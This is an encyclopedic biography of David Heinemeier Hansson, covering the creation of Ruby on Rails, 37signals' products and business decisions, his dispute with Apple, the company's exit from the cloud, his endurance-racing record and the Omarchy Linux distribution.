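# David Heinemeier Hansson: creator of Ruby on Rails and co-owner of 37signals

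## Early career in Denmark and the creation of Ruby on Rails

David Heinemeier Hansson, who goes by DHH, is a Danish programmer born in Copenhagen on 15 October 1979. He created Ruby on Rails, a web framework that provides the code most web applications need, so that programmers write only what is particular to theirs. Programmers listen to him largely because so many of them have earned a living with Rails, and because he has publicly tested his opinions at 37signals, the software company he owns with the designer Jason Fried.

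### Gaming sites and PHP

Hansson tried twice to learn programming as a child and failed both times, according to the account he gave in 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*. At about six, he typed games into an Amstrad home computer from code printed in magazines. Each game took about two hours to type, a single error could stop it from running, and he never understood what a variable was for. At eleven or twelve he tried EasyAMOS, a beginners' language for the Amiga computer, but got only as far as loops and conditionals and concluded that he might not be smart enough. He stayed close to programmers, though, and at fourteen he ran a bulletin board, a computer that others dialled into by telephone, from a bedroom with three phone lines. Its users swapped pirated software and demos, which were short showpieces of computer graphics and music.

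Hansson had his first success with the web in ninth grade, when he wrote a page in HTML, the markup language of web pages, on a school visit to a university and made the text blink at the first attempt. He began building video game review sites with friends from the demo scene, and in doing so learned PHP, a language for generating web pages on a server. In 1999 he founded Daily Rush, a Danish gaming news site and community, which he ran until 2001. Programming began to make sense to him also in 1999, according to Zacharia (2024) in *The Ruby on Rails origin story*. With PHP, a programmer changed a file, copied it to the server, reloaded the page and saw the result, and Hansson still holds other tools to that standard.

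Fried's company was then a web design firm in Chicago, and Hansson had followed its work for a couple of years. When Fried got stuck on a PHP problem and asked for help on a blog, Hansson emailed him the answer. According to Zacharia, Fried dates this to 1999 or 2000, but Hansson told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was 2001, after he had spent about eighteen months building gaming sites in PHP.

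The PHP problem arose in Singlefile, an application for tracking one's books and who had borrowed them. Hansson asked to see the code, told Fried that it was bad and offered to start over. He took his pay in laptops and equipment. The two then did several client jobs together, with 37signals designing and Hansson programming.

Heinemeier Hansson was still a student when he created Rails. The CV he later gave to the US Congress lists a bachelor's degree in business administration and computer science from Copenhagen Business School, dated 2005. His bachelor's project dealt with social software and used Instiki, a wiki program that he had written in Ruby and gave away. In November 2005, more than a year after Rails was made public, he moved to Chicago. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *David "DHH" Heinemeier Hansson (#195)*, that meeting Fried online was the whole reason he came to the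 United States.

### Ruby, Basecamp and the dates

Rails began as part of Basecamp, the project-management application that 37signals built after losing track of client work in email. Clients had usually expected PHP, but Basecamp had no client, so Hansson could choose the language. He had come across Ruby, which the Japanese programmer Yukihiro Matsumoto began designing in 1993, in magazine articles by Dave Thomas and Martin Fowler. They used it to explain programming techniques because people who knew only C, Java or PHP could still follow it. In 2019 he recalled on REWORK, the 37signals podcast, that such writers tended to open by admitting that hardly anyone used Ruby for commercial work. He gave himself a couple of weeks to fetch some records from a database with Ruby and show them on a web page. In 2019 he remembered this taking about a week, and in 2025 he said it took one weekend.

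Hansson was drawn to Ruby by how its code read. A Ruby programmer can write `user.upgrade if user.admin?`, and a person who has never programmed can guess that this upgrades the user if the user is an administrator. Ruby also lets programmers extend its most basic parts. Hansson gave numbers a `days` method, so that `5.days` yields the number of seconds in five days, which is useful for setting how long a program keeps a stored copy of a page. He also had a practical reason to choose Ruby, because he was the only programmer on Basecamp and the company did not want to hire more. In Redgate's interview *David Heinemeier Hansson*, he said that he had looked at Java and other environments and found nothing else that would let one person deliver the whole product.

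To build Basecamp in Ruby, Hansson had to write general-purpose code for working with the database and answering requests from browsers. About halfway through, he realised that other people could use this code, and he separated it from the rest of Basecamp and called it Rails. He later added "Ruby on" to the name because he could not get rails.com or rails.org.

Heinemeier Hansson gives 2003 as the year he created Ruby on Rails, both on his website and in his CV for Congress. He told Changelog, a software podcast, that the first bits came together that summer. His blog from the time supports this account. In July 2004 he wrote on dhh.dk that he had left PHP for Ruby about a year before, which conflicts with his recollection in the Redgate interview that he picked up Ruby in 2001. But when Basecamp opened on 5 February 2004, he announced it on dhh.dk as the result of four months of development,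 which puts the start in about October 2003. He may have spent the summer learning Ruby and writing the earliest pieces of the framework.

Hansson wrote the first Rails code in 2003, but other people could not use any of it until 2004. He showed slides to a few acquaintances over brunch in March, gave a two-hour talk at Roskilde University on 6 May, and on 30 May released Active Record, the part that deals with the database. He worked on the rest during a holiday in Italy, some of it on the train between Venice and Rome, and released Rails 0.5.0 on 24 July 2004. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is 2 years old* dates the project from the following day, when he announced the release on the Ruby mailing list. In Big Think's *Ruby Is Closer to Human Thought Than to Code*, he said he had waited about a year after deciding to release Rails because he wanted good documentation and an easy start for newcomers.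 Zacharia says the polishing took six months.

Heinemeier Hansson (2004) wrote in *Rails* that the first version's two main components came to just under 2,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to understand the whole framework. He added that one person had built it.

### How Rails works

A Rails application has three kinds of code. A *model* represents something the application stores, such as a project, and the rules that apply to it. A *view* is a template for a page, with gaps for the data. A *controller* receives a request from the browser, gets what it needs from the models and picks the view.

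Suppose someone using a project-management site clicks on project 7. The browser requests the address `/projects/7`, and Rails passes the request to the projects controller, which uses the Project model to fetch record 7 from the database. The view turns the record into a web page, and the server sends the page back. This separation let the designers at 37signals edit the view templates themselves and see the result by refreshing the browser.

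These parts have to find one another, and the database has to match them. Many Java frameworks of the time had programmers spell out the connections in configuration files. Rails follows a principle called convention over configuration: the framework assumes standard names and structures unless the programmer specifies others. Here is a complete description, in present-day Rails, of projects that have to-dos:

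```ruby
class Project < ApplicationRecord
  has_many :todos
end

class Todo < ApplicationRecord
  belongs_to :project
end
```

From these few lines Rails works out the following names:

| What the programmer writes | What Rails expects to find |
|---|---|
| `class Project` | a database table called `projects`, with a numbered `id` column |
| `class Todo` | a table called `todos`, also with an `id` column |
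| `has_many :todos` | the class `Todo`, and a column `project_id` in the `todos` table |
| `belongs_to :project` | the class `Project`, which it reaches through the same `project_id` column |

The programmer still has to create the two tables. After that, `project.todos` returns a project's to-dos. For project 7, Rails generates a query like `SELECT * FROM todos WHERE project_id = 7`. The line `project.todos.create(title: "Book the venue")` adds a to-do and sets its `project_id` to 7. The programmer doesn't have to write those queries, a file that matches classes to tables, or a method for reading each column. If the programmer adds a `due_on` column to the `todos` table, `todo.due_on` works with no change to the class. Extra code is needed only when the database departs from the convention. For example, if an old database keeps its projects in a table called `client_jobs`, the programmer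 adds `self.table_name = "client_jobs"` to the Project class.

`has_many` is a Rails method, though it looks like part of the Ruby language. When Ruby loads the class, it runs `has_many`, which adds the methods for finding and creating to-dos. This is metaprogramming, or code that generates code, and Hansson valued it more than almost anything else in Ruby. When a reader asked in July 2004 whether he would port Rails to PHP, he answered that PHP could not support everything that made Rails unique. Rails later influenced PHP frameworks, including CakePHP and Laravel.

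Two early accounts give some idea of how much work this saved. In July 2004 the developer Ryan Dlugosz wrote to Hansson about a colleague's talk on Hibernate, a Java tool for the same job as Active Record. The colleague had shown the audience many configuration files, a pile of required libraries and a class with thirty properties for a single table. He then got the same result from Active Record without any of the configuration. Dlugosz was an admirer, but he granted that Active Record could not do everything Hibernate did. The second account concerns a product that 37signals launched in January 2005 with 579 lines of Ruby. Coding Horror's *What Can You Build in 600 Lines of Code?* includes the reaction of the programmer Joseph Cooney, who was astonished by the number and had written single database procedures longer than that. The count must leave out Rails itself, which was already several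 times as long.

In March 2004 a programmer named Florian objected that every model inherits from Active Record, which ties an application's business logic to one way of storing data. Hansson agreed that he could not swap the storage layer for another, but said he willingly accepted this limitation in return for simpler code. He later told Redgate that Active Record had been the hardest part of Rails to write, because objects in a program and tables in a database do not correspond neatly and it is easy to treat them as more alike than they are.

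### Reception, a book and two awards

About 500 people downloaded Rails in the first 48 hours. One early reviewer, Naseby, was disappointed to find no new idea in it. Hansson agreed, and said Rails was "designed to be boring". He wrote that he had taken familiar patterns and other people's ideas, and that his own part was "selection and simplification".

In the week of the release, Hansson wrote that he loved picking on Java programmers and described their working conditions as a sweatshop. On REWORK, he later called his methods guerrilla marketing. He deliberately provoked people, but he also recorded video demonstrations, which few open-source projects did then, and pointed to Basecamp as proof that Rails worked. Zacharia notes that this approach won followers and made enemies.

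A more careful objection came in June 2005 from Paul, a web developer who built commercial sites with an older tool, mod_perl. He worried that if he switched to Rails and a client then needed something it could not do, he would be stuck, since "the designers of any web application framework can never have thought of everything". Hansson answered in a dhh.dk post, *Preserving survival rules in face of enthusiasm*. Most of the post argues that people who have suffered from a passing fashion adopt a rule against new tools, and that they should reconsider the rule each time. On flexibility, Hansson pointed to another programmer, Mike Clark, who encouraged Rails users to read the framework's source code and change it where they needed to.

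Clark's reply is partly convincing for a framework small enough that one person could read all of it. It answered Paul's other worry less well. He repeated in the comments that, with paying clients, he needed tools that were stable, well supported and unlikely to change while he relied on them. Rails was then six months away from version 1.0. Another commenter, Eelco, followed the project with interest but thought the benefits and drawbacks of switching would be about equal for his company.

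Hansson did not mind losing such people. The following April, a blogger named Cedric praised Rails but predicted that it would never become mainstream. Hansson replied that he was not sure he wanted it to, in a post archived beside dhh.dk's *It Just Doesn't Matter to Shiny Happy People*. He wrote that enough businesses already depended on Rails to keep it alive, and that a mass audience would bring in people who did not care about it and slow the work down.

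Rails was poorly documented in its first year, and Hansson helped to fix this with *Agile Web Development with Rails* (2005), which he wrote with Dave Thomas, one of the two authors whose articles had led him to Ruby. The text, more than 500 pages long, was ready in May, but editing and printing would have delayed publication until about August. Hansson persuaded Thomas, who was also the publisher, to sell the unfinished book as a download. It sold more than 1,000 copies in its first week.

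In 2005, Google and the publisher O'Reilly named Hansson the year's best hacker, meaning a gifted programmer, for his work on Rails. A Jolt award, a trade prize for software products and books, followed in 2006.

### Rails since then

On his website, Hansson lists Shopify, Airbnb, Coinbase, Square, Instacart, Gusto, 1Password, GitHub and X among the companies that got their start with Rails, and he puts the combined worth of companies like these at more than half a trillion dollars. X, then called Twitter, replaced Rails in its user interface in 2011 because of concerns about performance, and for years critics repeated that Rails could not scale. Hansson usually responds by citing Shopify. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that its Rails software handled about a million requests a second on Black Friday. A company with enough engineers can run Rails at very large scale, though Twitter chose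 not to.

Rails is still in active development. Version 8.0, released in November 2024, made it easier for a single developer to run an application without renting a hosting platform. Version 8.1 followed in October 2025, and the current release, 8.1.3, came out on 24 March 2026. Hansson started the Rails Foundation in 2022 and chairs it. The foundation works on documentation, education, marketing and events.

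Other programmers joined Hansson in writing Rails early on. Those who sent him the most corrections gained direct access to the code and became the core team, which included Jamis Buck, the first programmer he hired at 37signals, and Tobias Lütke, who went on to build Shopify. Version 1.0 came out on 13 December 2005. In *Ruby on Rails 1.0 announced*, Heinemeier Hansson (2005) credited patches from hundreds of contributors. In *Ruby on Rails 1.0 is live (with a new site too)*, Jason Fried (2005) wrote that 37signals programmers made up a third of the core team. By 2019 Hansson was speaking of thousands of contributors, and he was still writing parts of the framework and reviewing other people's changes. Seven years later, he told Rails developers that he had retired as a professional programmer.

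## 37signals: ownership, products and books with Jason Fried

Hansson gives Rails away, and his company, 37signals, sells software built with it. Fried founded 37signals in 1999 with Carlos Segura and Ernest Kim. They named it after 37 radio signals that the astronomer Paul Horowitz had picked out as possible messages from extraterrestrials. Hansson began working for it later as an outside programmer, so he is not one of the founders. But the 37signals developer site lists him as "CTO [chief technology officer] & Co-founder", and he called himself a co-founder before Congress in 2020. "Co-founder" describes his role in the Basecamp software, which he programmed, more accurately than his role in the firm. On his blog, he now describes himself as co-owner and CTO.

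Heinemeier Hansson became a partner in 37signals before the summer of 2006, though the exact date is unclear. In his CV, he dates his post as CTO to 2003. In August 2005, before he moved to Chicago, he wrote on dhh.dk about how "we run 37signals". By July 2006 he owned enough of the company to sell part of his share to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

Hansson described the terms of Jeff Bezos's investment in *The deal Jeff Bezos got on Basecamp*, a 2017 post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise. Bezos bought a minority stake with no control. The money went to Fried and Hansson personally, a few million dollars each, because the company was already profitable. In return Bezos received a share of each year's profits, just as they did. He had one chance, after about seven years, to make them buy the stake back, but he didn't take it. By 2017 his share of the profits had repaid his investment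 five times over. Bezos had wanted a larger stake, but the partners sold only enough to protect themselves if Basecamp failed. Hansson wrote that the money let them turn down venture capitalists and buyers and keep going.

Bezos still held the stake in 2017, but it is unclear whether he does now. Hansson mentioned the purchase to Congress in 2020 without saying whether Bezos had kept the stake, and on his website he now writes only that he owns the business with Fried.

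### From Basecamp to Fizzy

Basecamp gives a team one place for a project's to-do lists, messages, files and deadlines. 37signals sells it as software as a service, meaning it runs on the company's servers and customers pay a subscription. The company rewrote it from scratch for Basecamp 2, in 2012, and again for Basecamp 3. The fifth version came out in May 2026 with a new text editor, voice notes, a permanent sidebar for new messages and keyboard shortcuts for almost everything. Hansson (2026) wrote in *Basecamp Five* that about a million people used it each day and that some customers from early 2004 were still using it.

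Several smaller services followed the original Basecamp. Backpack (2005) stored personal notes and lists, Campfire (2006) was a chat room for teams, and Highrise (2007) tracked a business's contacts with its customers. In February 2014 the company decided to concentrate on its main product and renamed itself Basecamp. It turned Highrise into a separately managed company, took it back in 2018 and closed it to new customers later that year.

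The company's second big product was HEY, a paid email service that launched in June 2020. Users decide whether to accept mail from each new sender, and HEY keeps newsletters and receipts apart from personal messages. *We will monetize by charging money* (Hansson, 2021) states the business plan in its title and recounts how the company found it nearly impossible to charge individuals when it tried with a personal product in 2005. On his website, Heinemeier Hansson says HEY has tens of thousands of customers, a respectable number for paid email but small compared with Basecamp's. With two main products, the company went back to the name 37signals in May 2022.

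In January 2024 Fried and Hansson tried to sell software without a subscription, under the name ONCE. Customers would pay once for a program, install it on their own server and have access to its code. The first program was a new Campfire, at $299. *Campfire Is ONCE #1* (2024) quotes Fried's announcement, in which he said that 37signals had helped lead the industry into software as a service and now meant to "help lead the way out". Hansson was more guarded, and wrote that subscriptions were still great for software that needed to be a service.

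The one-time fee did not catch on with customers. "That didn't work," Hansson (2026) wrote in *ONCE (Again)* in March 2026. Campfire had earned back what it cost to make, he wrote, "but that was it". By then 37signals had made Campfire free, along with Writebook, a program for publishing books on the web. The original plan had called for a separate server for each program, so 37signals made a free tool that runs several on one machine and reused the ONCE name for it.

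Fizzy, released in December 2025, tracks work as cards that move across columns, a method known as kanban. 37signals sells it as a hosted service and also publishes the code. Hansson explained on the company's podcast, in *ONCE app server*, that people may do almost anything with their own copy as long as they do not compete with the hosted version. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source most programmers use, does not accept this restriction, though Hansson's later March post described Fizzy as open source with a permissive licence. When he published the licence, Hansson argued that junior programmers and AI models both need more code from real commercial products to learn from.

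### Congress, Apple and the launch of HEY

On 17 January 2020, a US House antitrust subcommittee met in Boulder, Colorado, to hear from smaller companies about the power of the largest technology firms. Roberts (2020) reported in *‘Congress, you’re our last hope.’* that Hansson spoke alongside executives from PopSockets, Sonos and Tile. According to BizWest's *Big tech in hot seat at CU congressional hearing* (2020), he borrowed Princess Leia's plea from *Star Wars* to ask Congress for help.

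Hansson (2020) gave more detail in *Written Testimony of David Heinemeier Hansson*, telling the subcommittee that Google searches brought in about 40% of Basecamp's marketing traffic, while other search engines each rarely reached 1%. Competitors bought ads that appeared on searches for "Basecamp", and one ad filled a phone's whole screen with the words "Dump Basecamp Now". The company was spending up to $72,000 a year on ads for its own name. Google had said in 2019 that it stops competitors from using a trademark once the owner complains. Hansson answered that a complaint took weeks and covered only the ads it listed, and that one advertiser was back two months later.

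Hansson also said that in 2017 Basecamp spent tens of thousands of dollars on Facebook ads aimed at people who resembled its customers, and that these ads did better than any other internet advertising it had tried. The company then stopped using personal data in this way for privacy reasons. Hansson admitted that this had slowed its growth, and asked Congress to ban such targeting unless people had explicitly agreed to it.

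Hansson compared the 30% Apple took from sales inside iPhone apps with the roughly 2% Basecamp paid to process credit cards. Basecamp avoided Apple's fee by selling subscriptions only on its website. Apple's rules then barred the app from signing up new customers, or even mentioning that they could sign up on the web. Hansson asked Congress to let developers tell customers where to pay and to bring the fee down to about 3%. He wrote that the company lived in constant fear that Apple would block its next update.

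Apple did so five months later. HEY opened on 15 June 2020, and Apple had already approved the first version of its iPhone app. As *HEY Rejected From the App Store* (2020) recounts, Apple then refused a bug-fix update because the app did not offer Apple's payment system. HEY's page about the dispute still includes Hansson's posts from 16 June. He wrote that Apple had telephoned and threatened to remove the app. He called Apple's managers gangsters and said he would burn the house down himself before paying them. He also wrote that he had told Congress he was worried about what Apple might do to a direct competitor. His written testimony does not include that warning, though he may have given it aloud.

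In a letter quoted by SiliconANGLE, Apple's reviewers objected that the app did nothing until its user had bought a subscription somewhere else, and suggested a free version with limited features as a way to comply. Phil Schiller, then Apple's head of marketing, made the same point in an interview excerpted in *It Doesn’t Work* (2020). He said Apple exempted "reader" apps such as Netflix but had never exempted email. Customers who download an app and find only a login box have some reason to complain, but Apple had accepted the Basecamp app for years on the same terms, and Hansson listed other email apps that worked the same way. He wrote that when he raised them on the phone, the reviewer refused to discuss other apps.

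The two companies settled within a week, just before Apple's annual developer conference. According to MacRumors' *Apple Approves Basecamp's Email App 'Hey'* (2020), the new version let anyone create a free account with a random address that worked for 14 days. The app now worked when people downloaded it, much as Apple's letter had proposed, but HEY did not adopt Apple's payment system and Hansson paid no commission. That September, Basecamp helped start the Coalition for App Fairness, a group of developers who campaign against Apple's rules.

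Hansson got most of what he had asked Congress for in 2025, when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, won a US court ruling that allowed apps in Apple's American store to send customers to a website to pay. HEY then went on sale in its iPhone app there. Hansson, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2025), called Apple's fee "ludicrously egregious" but wrote that he cared just as much about billing customers directly, so that the company could give refunds and people could keep their subscription if they changed phones. Within days he was complaining that Apple had held up another bug fix.

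### The 2021 ban on political discussion

In April 2021 Fried announced that employees could no longer hold "societal and political discussions" on the company's internal Basecamp account, calling them a major distraction. Hansson defended the rule in his own post and wrote that people could still talk politics elsewhere. The company would still take positions on matters that affected its business, such as privacy and antitrust, so Hansson could continue his campaign against Apple. In the same announcement, Fried abolished committees, including one on diversity that many employees had joined.

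The argument behind the ban had started over a list of customers' names that employees found funny, which they had kept for years under the title "Best Names Ever". Many of the names were American or European, but others were Asian or African, and the technology journalist Casey Newton reported that the list began to make people uncomfortable. Employees told Newton that they had been discussing the company's own failings and that Fried and Hansson were now treating this as politics. Hansson agreed that the list had been wrong, but he objected to a colleague's use of a chart that shows a pyramid with everyday prejudice at the bottom and genocide at the top. He thought using it made a reasonable discussion impossible.

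Fried and Hansson offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave over the changes. About a third of the staff, some twenty people, accepted. The generous offer may have drawn some who were ready to leave anyway, so the number does not measure opposition exactly, but few companies lose a third of their staff over a rule about internal messages. Fried apologised within days for the damage, but the rule stayed in place.

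### Leaving the cloud

Hansson's next public campaign was about the company's use of cloud services. By 2022, 37signals was spending $3.2 million a year on them, mostly with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and storage over the internet. He told the BBC that seeing the bill every week had "radicalised" him. In 37signals' *Why we're leaving the cloud*, he also objected that the internet, designed to survive the loss of any one part, now ran largely on machines owned by a few corporations.

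The company bought about $700,000 of Dell servers, put them in data centres where it already rented space, and moved seven applications onto them by the summer of 2023. Hansson spent months on Kamal, a free tool that installs a web application on any server, so that his staff would not have to use Kubernetes, a more complicated system for the same job. In *A pond of interesting problems* (2026), Hansson gives this as an example of how owning a successful business lets him choose work that interests him.

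The savings grew as old contracts ended. In June 2024, BBC's *Are rainy days ahead for cloud computing?* reported that leaving the cloud would add more than $1 million to that year's profit. Hansson (2024) wrote in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years* that the annual cloud bill was down to $1.3 million by October, all of it for file storage that the company had under contract with Amazon until the following summer.

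By March 2025, the storage bill had reached almost $1.5 million a year. That month, in *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit*, Hansson (2025) calculated the savings from moving the files as well. Over five years, staying would cost about $7.5 million. New storage hardware cost $1.5 million, and supporting it would cost a little under $1 million, for a saving of about $5 million. The Stack, a trade publication, reported that Amazon waived a $250,000 charge for taking the data out.

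Jeremy Daer, the programmer who ran the move of about five billion files, described it in 37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3*. His software copied the files, then compared the two collections repeatedly until nothing was missing. Checking took as much effort as copying, and the worst moment was pressing delete. The products stayed up and in use throughout, though at one point the transfer used so much of a shared network link that it caused errors elsewhere. Daer acknowledged that one bug could still affect both places where the company keeps its files, because both use equipment and software from the same supplier. He wanted a third copy on a different system.

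Basecamp's *We left the cloud* puts the total saving at about $10 million over five years, with no new staff. This is a projection by the people who made the decision, but it is based on actual bills, and the hardware paid for itself within a year. It is less clear how far other companies could do the same, because 37signals already had data-centre space, spare power and an experienced operations team. Hansson acknowledged that a company without its own racks would have to rent them. He still recommends the cloud to new companies that may not last eighteen months and to those whose traffic rises and falls sharply.

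*The cloud isn't the issue, you're just using it wrong* argues that companies like 37signals should rent finished services instead of servers, because finished services leave less for their own staff to run. Hansson replied that his operations team had stayed about the same size in the cloud and out of it. The calculation can differ for a larger company. An executive at the travel company Expedia told the BBC that the cloud let the company run its software close to customers around the world and concentrate on travel.

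### Four books about running a company

Hansson and Fried have been turning decisions like these into advice since 2006. Their first book together, *Getting Real*, takes Basecamp, which had a single programmer, as its model. It argues that a small team should build less software than its competitors, release it to customers early and skip long specifications written before anyone has used the product.

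*Rework* (2010) applies the same thinking to business in general. It argues that most companies can start without investors, a long-range plan or a large staff, and should charge for what they make from the beginning. Fried and Heinemeier Hansson mention in it that Basecamp launched before it could bill customers, since the first payments were not due for a month. Heinemeier Hansson said in 2020 that the book had sold more than half a million copies, and now says more than a million. None of Bezos's money went into the company, so it does not contradict the book's advice against investors, but it did make that advice easier for them to follow.

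In *Remote* (2013), Hansson and Fried argue that offices interrupt people too often for concentrated work, and that companies that hire anywhere can choose from far more candidates. Hansson had written most of Basecamp from Copenhagen while Fried was in Chicago, and by 2020 the company's 56 employees were spread across the United States and a few other countries. The pandemic that year renewed interest in the book.

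The latest, *It Doesn't Have to Be Crazy at Work*, came out in October 2018, although Hansson's CV dates it to 2017. It blames long hours and constant urgency on the pursuit of growth, and recommends forty-hour weeks, fewer meetings and no sales targets. 37signals works in six-week cycles and cuts down any project that does not fit. Hansson also complained to Congress about Amazon, his own investor's company. He said that it accounted for 90% of the book's sales, and that when it ran out of copies, the book might as well not have existed.

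The fight with Apple over HEY tested the claim in the book's title. On 17 June 2020, two days after HEY launched, Hansson told the podcaster Peter McCormack that he had published a book about calm and yet "it's been totally crazy at work" (*WBD234 Audio Transcription*, 2020). Apple caused that emergency, and Hansson and Fried never promised that a company could avoid every emergency. But Hansson chose to respond with a public campaign that put the new product at risk, when Apple's letter had offered a compromise close to the one he accepted within the week. He might have had a calmer week if he had taken Apple's offer, though perhaps on worse terms.

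Even planned launches can suspend the routine. In 37signals' *Clearing the decks for launch*, Hansson and Fried explained that they had paused normal processes and put off less important work to finish Basecamp 5. 37signals' *Launch details & decisions* describes two or three hectic weeks of customer email afterwards, although the software held up well. Hansson spoke to the Rails podcaster Robby Russell in the week of the launch. According to Russell (2026), in *On Rails*, 37signals was reconsidering its six-week cycle because AI had made it so easy to try out an idea.

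## Work outside 37signals: racing, Shopify and Omarchy

Hansson has raced in the 24 Hours of Le Mans, the best-known endurance race, thirteen times since 2012. In America he races with Tobias Lütke, the early Rails contributor who built Shopify. Hansson has been on Shopify's board since November 2024. In 2025 he created Omarchy, a Linux operating system, and Lütke is one of its patrons.

### The Le Mans record

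In an endurance race, two or more drivers take turns in the same car, and several classes of car share the track. The FIA, the governing body of world motor sport, grades drivers as Bronze, Silver, Gold or Platinum. Bronze drivers are amateurs, while Gold and Platinum drivers are mostly professionals. Some classes require every crew to include a driver from the lower grades. For example, IMSA (2026) requires at least one Bronze or Silver driver in each car in a junior series it organises in America. Such rules let a programmer such as Hansson race alongside professionals. They also make a fast amateur valuable, because the professionals in rival cars tend to be closely matched.

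Trending Sports Updates' *Lutke, Beche Join TDS Racing for LMP2 Campaign* (2025) lists Hansson as a Silver-graded driver. He has raced mostly in LMP2, a class of purpose-built racing cars just below the fastest class, but also in GTE Am, a class for modified road cars whose crews had to include amateurs.

His best season was 2014, when he drove an Aston Martin in GTE Am. He won the class at Le Mans with two other Danes, Kristian Poulsen and Nicki Thiim, and won the GTE Am drivers' title in the FIA World Endurance Championship. In eight races he finished first four times and second four times. He was runner-up in the LMP2 standings in 2013 and in GTE Am in 2016, and won LMP2 races at Sebring in 2019 and Monza in 2023.

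These are his results at Le Mans:

| Year | Team | Class | Overall | In class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | OAK Racing | LMP2 | 14th | 7th |
| 2013 | OAK Racing | LMP2 | 8th | 2nd |
| 2014 | Aston Martin Racing | GTE Am | 17th | 1st |
| 2015 | Extreme Speed Motorsports | LMP2 | 28th | 10th |
| 2016 | Abu Dhabi-Proton Racing | GTE Am | 28th | 3rd |
| 2017 | Vaillante Rebellion | LMP2 | disqualified | disqualified |
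| 2018 | Jackie Chan DC Racing | LMP2 | did not finish | did not finish |
| 2019 | Jackie Chan DC Racing | LMP2 | did not finish | did not finish |
| 2022 | Inter Europol Competition | LMP2 | 18th | 14th |
| 2023 | Jota | LMP2 | 24th | 13th |
| 2024 | Nielsen Racing | LMP2 | 25th | 11th |
| 2025 | United Autosports | LMP2 | 24th | 7th |
| 2026 | Nielsen Racing | LMP2 | 32nd | 18th |

On his website, Heinemeier Hansson correctly gives his number of Le Mans starts, his 2014 win and his 2016 third place. He dates his second place in LMP2 to 2015, apparently by mistake, since it came in 2013 and he was tenth in 2015. In the short biography on his blog, he writes that he "won at Le Mans" without mentioning that it was a class win and that sixteen cars finished ahead of his Aston Martin.

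He also writes, correctly, that he stood on the overall podium in 2017. He, Nelson Piquet Jr. and Mathias Beche finished third overall and second in LMP2, and the FIA's race report described them on the podium. The stewards then disqualified the car, and the FIA's *Final Classification* (2017) gives it no position.

The car had a faulty starter motor. To restart after a pit stop, the mechanics had to hit the starter's solenoid, an electrical switch, which they could reach only by removing the rear bodywork and wing and then the engine cover. According to the stewards' decision, quoted by Speedcafe, the team admitted making a hole in a second set of bodywork and fitting it during the race so that the mechanics could reach the solenoid without removing anything. Teams may not alter approved bodywork. The organisers' statement on the 24 Hours of Le Mans website lists a second infraction, that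 someone worked on the car without permission in the closed area where cars wait for inspection after the race. The team said it would appeal, but the disqualification stands. Neither infraction involved Hansson's driving, but his website mentions the podium without the disqualification.

### Shopify, on the track and on the board

Lütke took up racing later in life and competes as a Bronze driver. When he joined Hansson at the Era Motorsport team for the 2025 American season, he said that racing prototypes with him "was not on my 2025 bingo card", according to RACER's *Lütke joins Era Motorsport for LMP2 run* (2024). They ended the season with third place in LMP2 at Petit Le Mans, a ten-hour race in Georgia, sharing the car with Oliver Jarvis. O'Connell (2025) calls the two longtime friends and business associates in *TDS Racing unveils revamped line-up for 2026 IMSA season*.

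For 2026 they moved to the French team TDS Racing, and Shopify came with them as a sponsor. According to IMSA's *TDS Racing Reveals Refreshed LMP2 Lineup* (2025), Lütke was to drive the full season with Beche, one of Hansson's two co-drivers in the car that was disqualified in 2017, and Hansson was to join them when schedules allowed. Hansson drove in five races. His best result was third in LMP2 at Road America, and the others ranged from seventh to twelfth.

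Hansson and Lütke raced against each other at Le Mans that June. Lütke made his debut there with TDS, according to lemans.racing's *Tobias Lutke*, while Hansson drove for Nielsen Racing with Jack Doohan and Edward Pearson. Hansson finished eighteenth in LMP2, the lowest of his ten class finishes at Le Mans.

IMSA announced on 20 October 2026 that TDS would expand to two cars in the American championship in 2027. Sportscar365's *TDS Returns to Two-Car LMP2 Effort in 2027* reported that Steven Thomas, who had retired from full-time racing there a year earlier, would return. The provisional entry list puts Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, in the first car and Hansson, a Shopify director, in the second with Thomas and Scott Huffaker. In December the team took the name of its sponsor, Shopify. It will race as Shopify Rebellion by TDS and also enter the European Le Mans Series, Persad (2026) reported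 in *TDS Racing rebrands as Shopify Rebellion by TDS for 2027*.

Shopify runs online shops for other businesses. On his website, Heinemeier Hansson calls it the most successful Rails company of all time and puts its market value at more than $100 billion. He usually cites it as proof that Rails can scale. As a director, he now has a financial and professional interest in Shopify as well as a technical one, but the company had grown large on Rails well before he joined the board.

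Hansson's other business interests are in Denmark, where he lived from 2020 to 2023. He invested in five young companies, Workfeed, Ziik, Turis, Servicelovers and Upteko, choosing software and technology firms that were based in Denmark and meant to stay there. In 2023 he received IT-Prisen, a Danish information technology prize, which he says was partly for this work. He is not currently making new start-up investments.

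Hansson's investments in the five Danish companies are slightly at odds with his advice to founders. In *Rework* he and Fried argued that most companies could start without investors, and in July 2026 Hansson repeated that small software teams don't need much capital and can skip the "investor rat race". But he did not say that nobody should take an investor's money, and he had sold shares to Bezos himself.

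### Omarchy

Linux is a free operating system whose code anyone may change. Most people install it as a distribution, a version already bundled with other software. Omarchy is a distribution for developers, built on Arch Linux. Arch gives its users a basic system and leaves most other choices to them, while Omarchy makes those choices in advance.

Hansson had been fighting Apple in public since 2020, which may have made it easier for him to leave the Mac. On his website he gives a more personal reason, saying he created Omarchy "in search of The Perfect Computer" and wanted it to look and work nothing like a Mac or Windows.

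Omarchy builds on several projects, including Hyprland, Quickshell and Mise. Hyprland arranges windows side by side to fill the screen and lets the user move between them from the keyboard. Quickshell is a toolkit for making the bars, menus and panels around those windows. Mise installs programming languages and keeps track of which version each project needs. An Arch user could find and configure all of these separately, but Omarchy sets them up to work together and includes themes that change how everything looks. The approach resembles convention over configuration in Rails.

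Battery life is a common worry for people who put Linux on a laptop. In April 2026, Hansson reported that a new Dell laptop with an Intel Panther Lake chip drew as little as 1.4 watts when idle under Omarchy, low enough for the battery to last more than 47 hours. In ordinary mixed use on another machine, he got about 16 hours, up from roughly six before. These are one enthusiast's measurements, and much of the improvement comes from Intel's chip.

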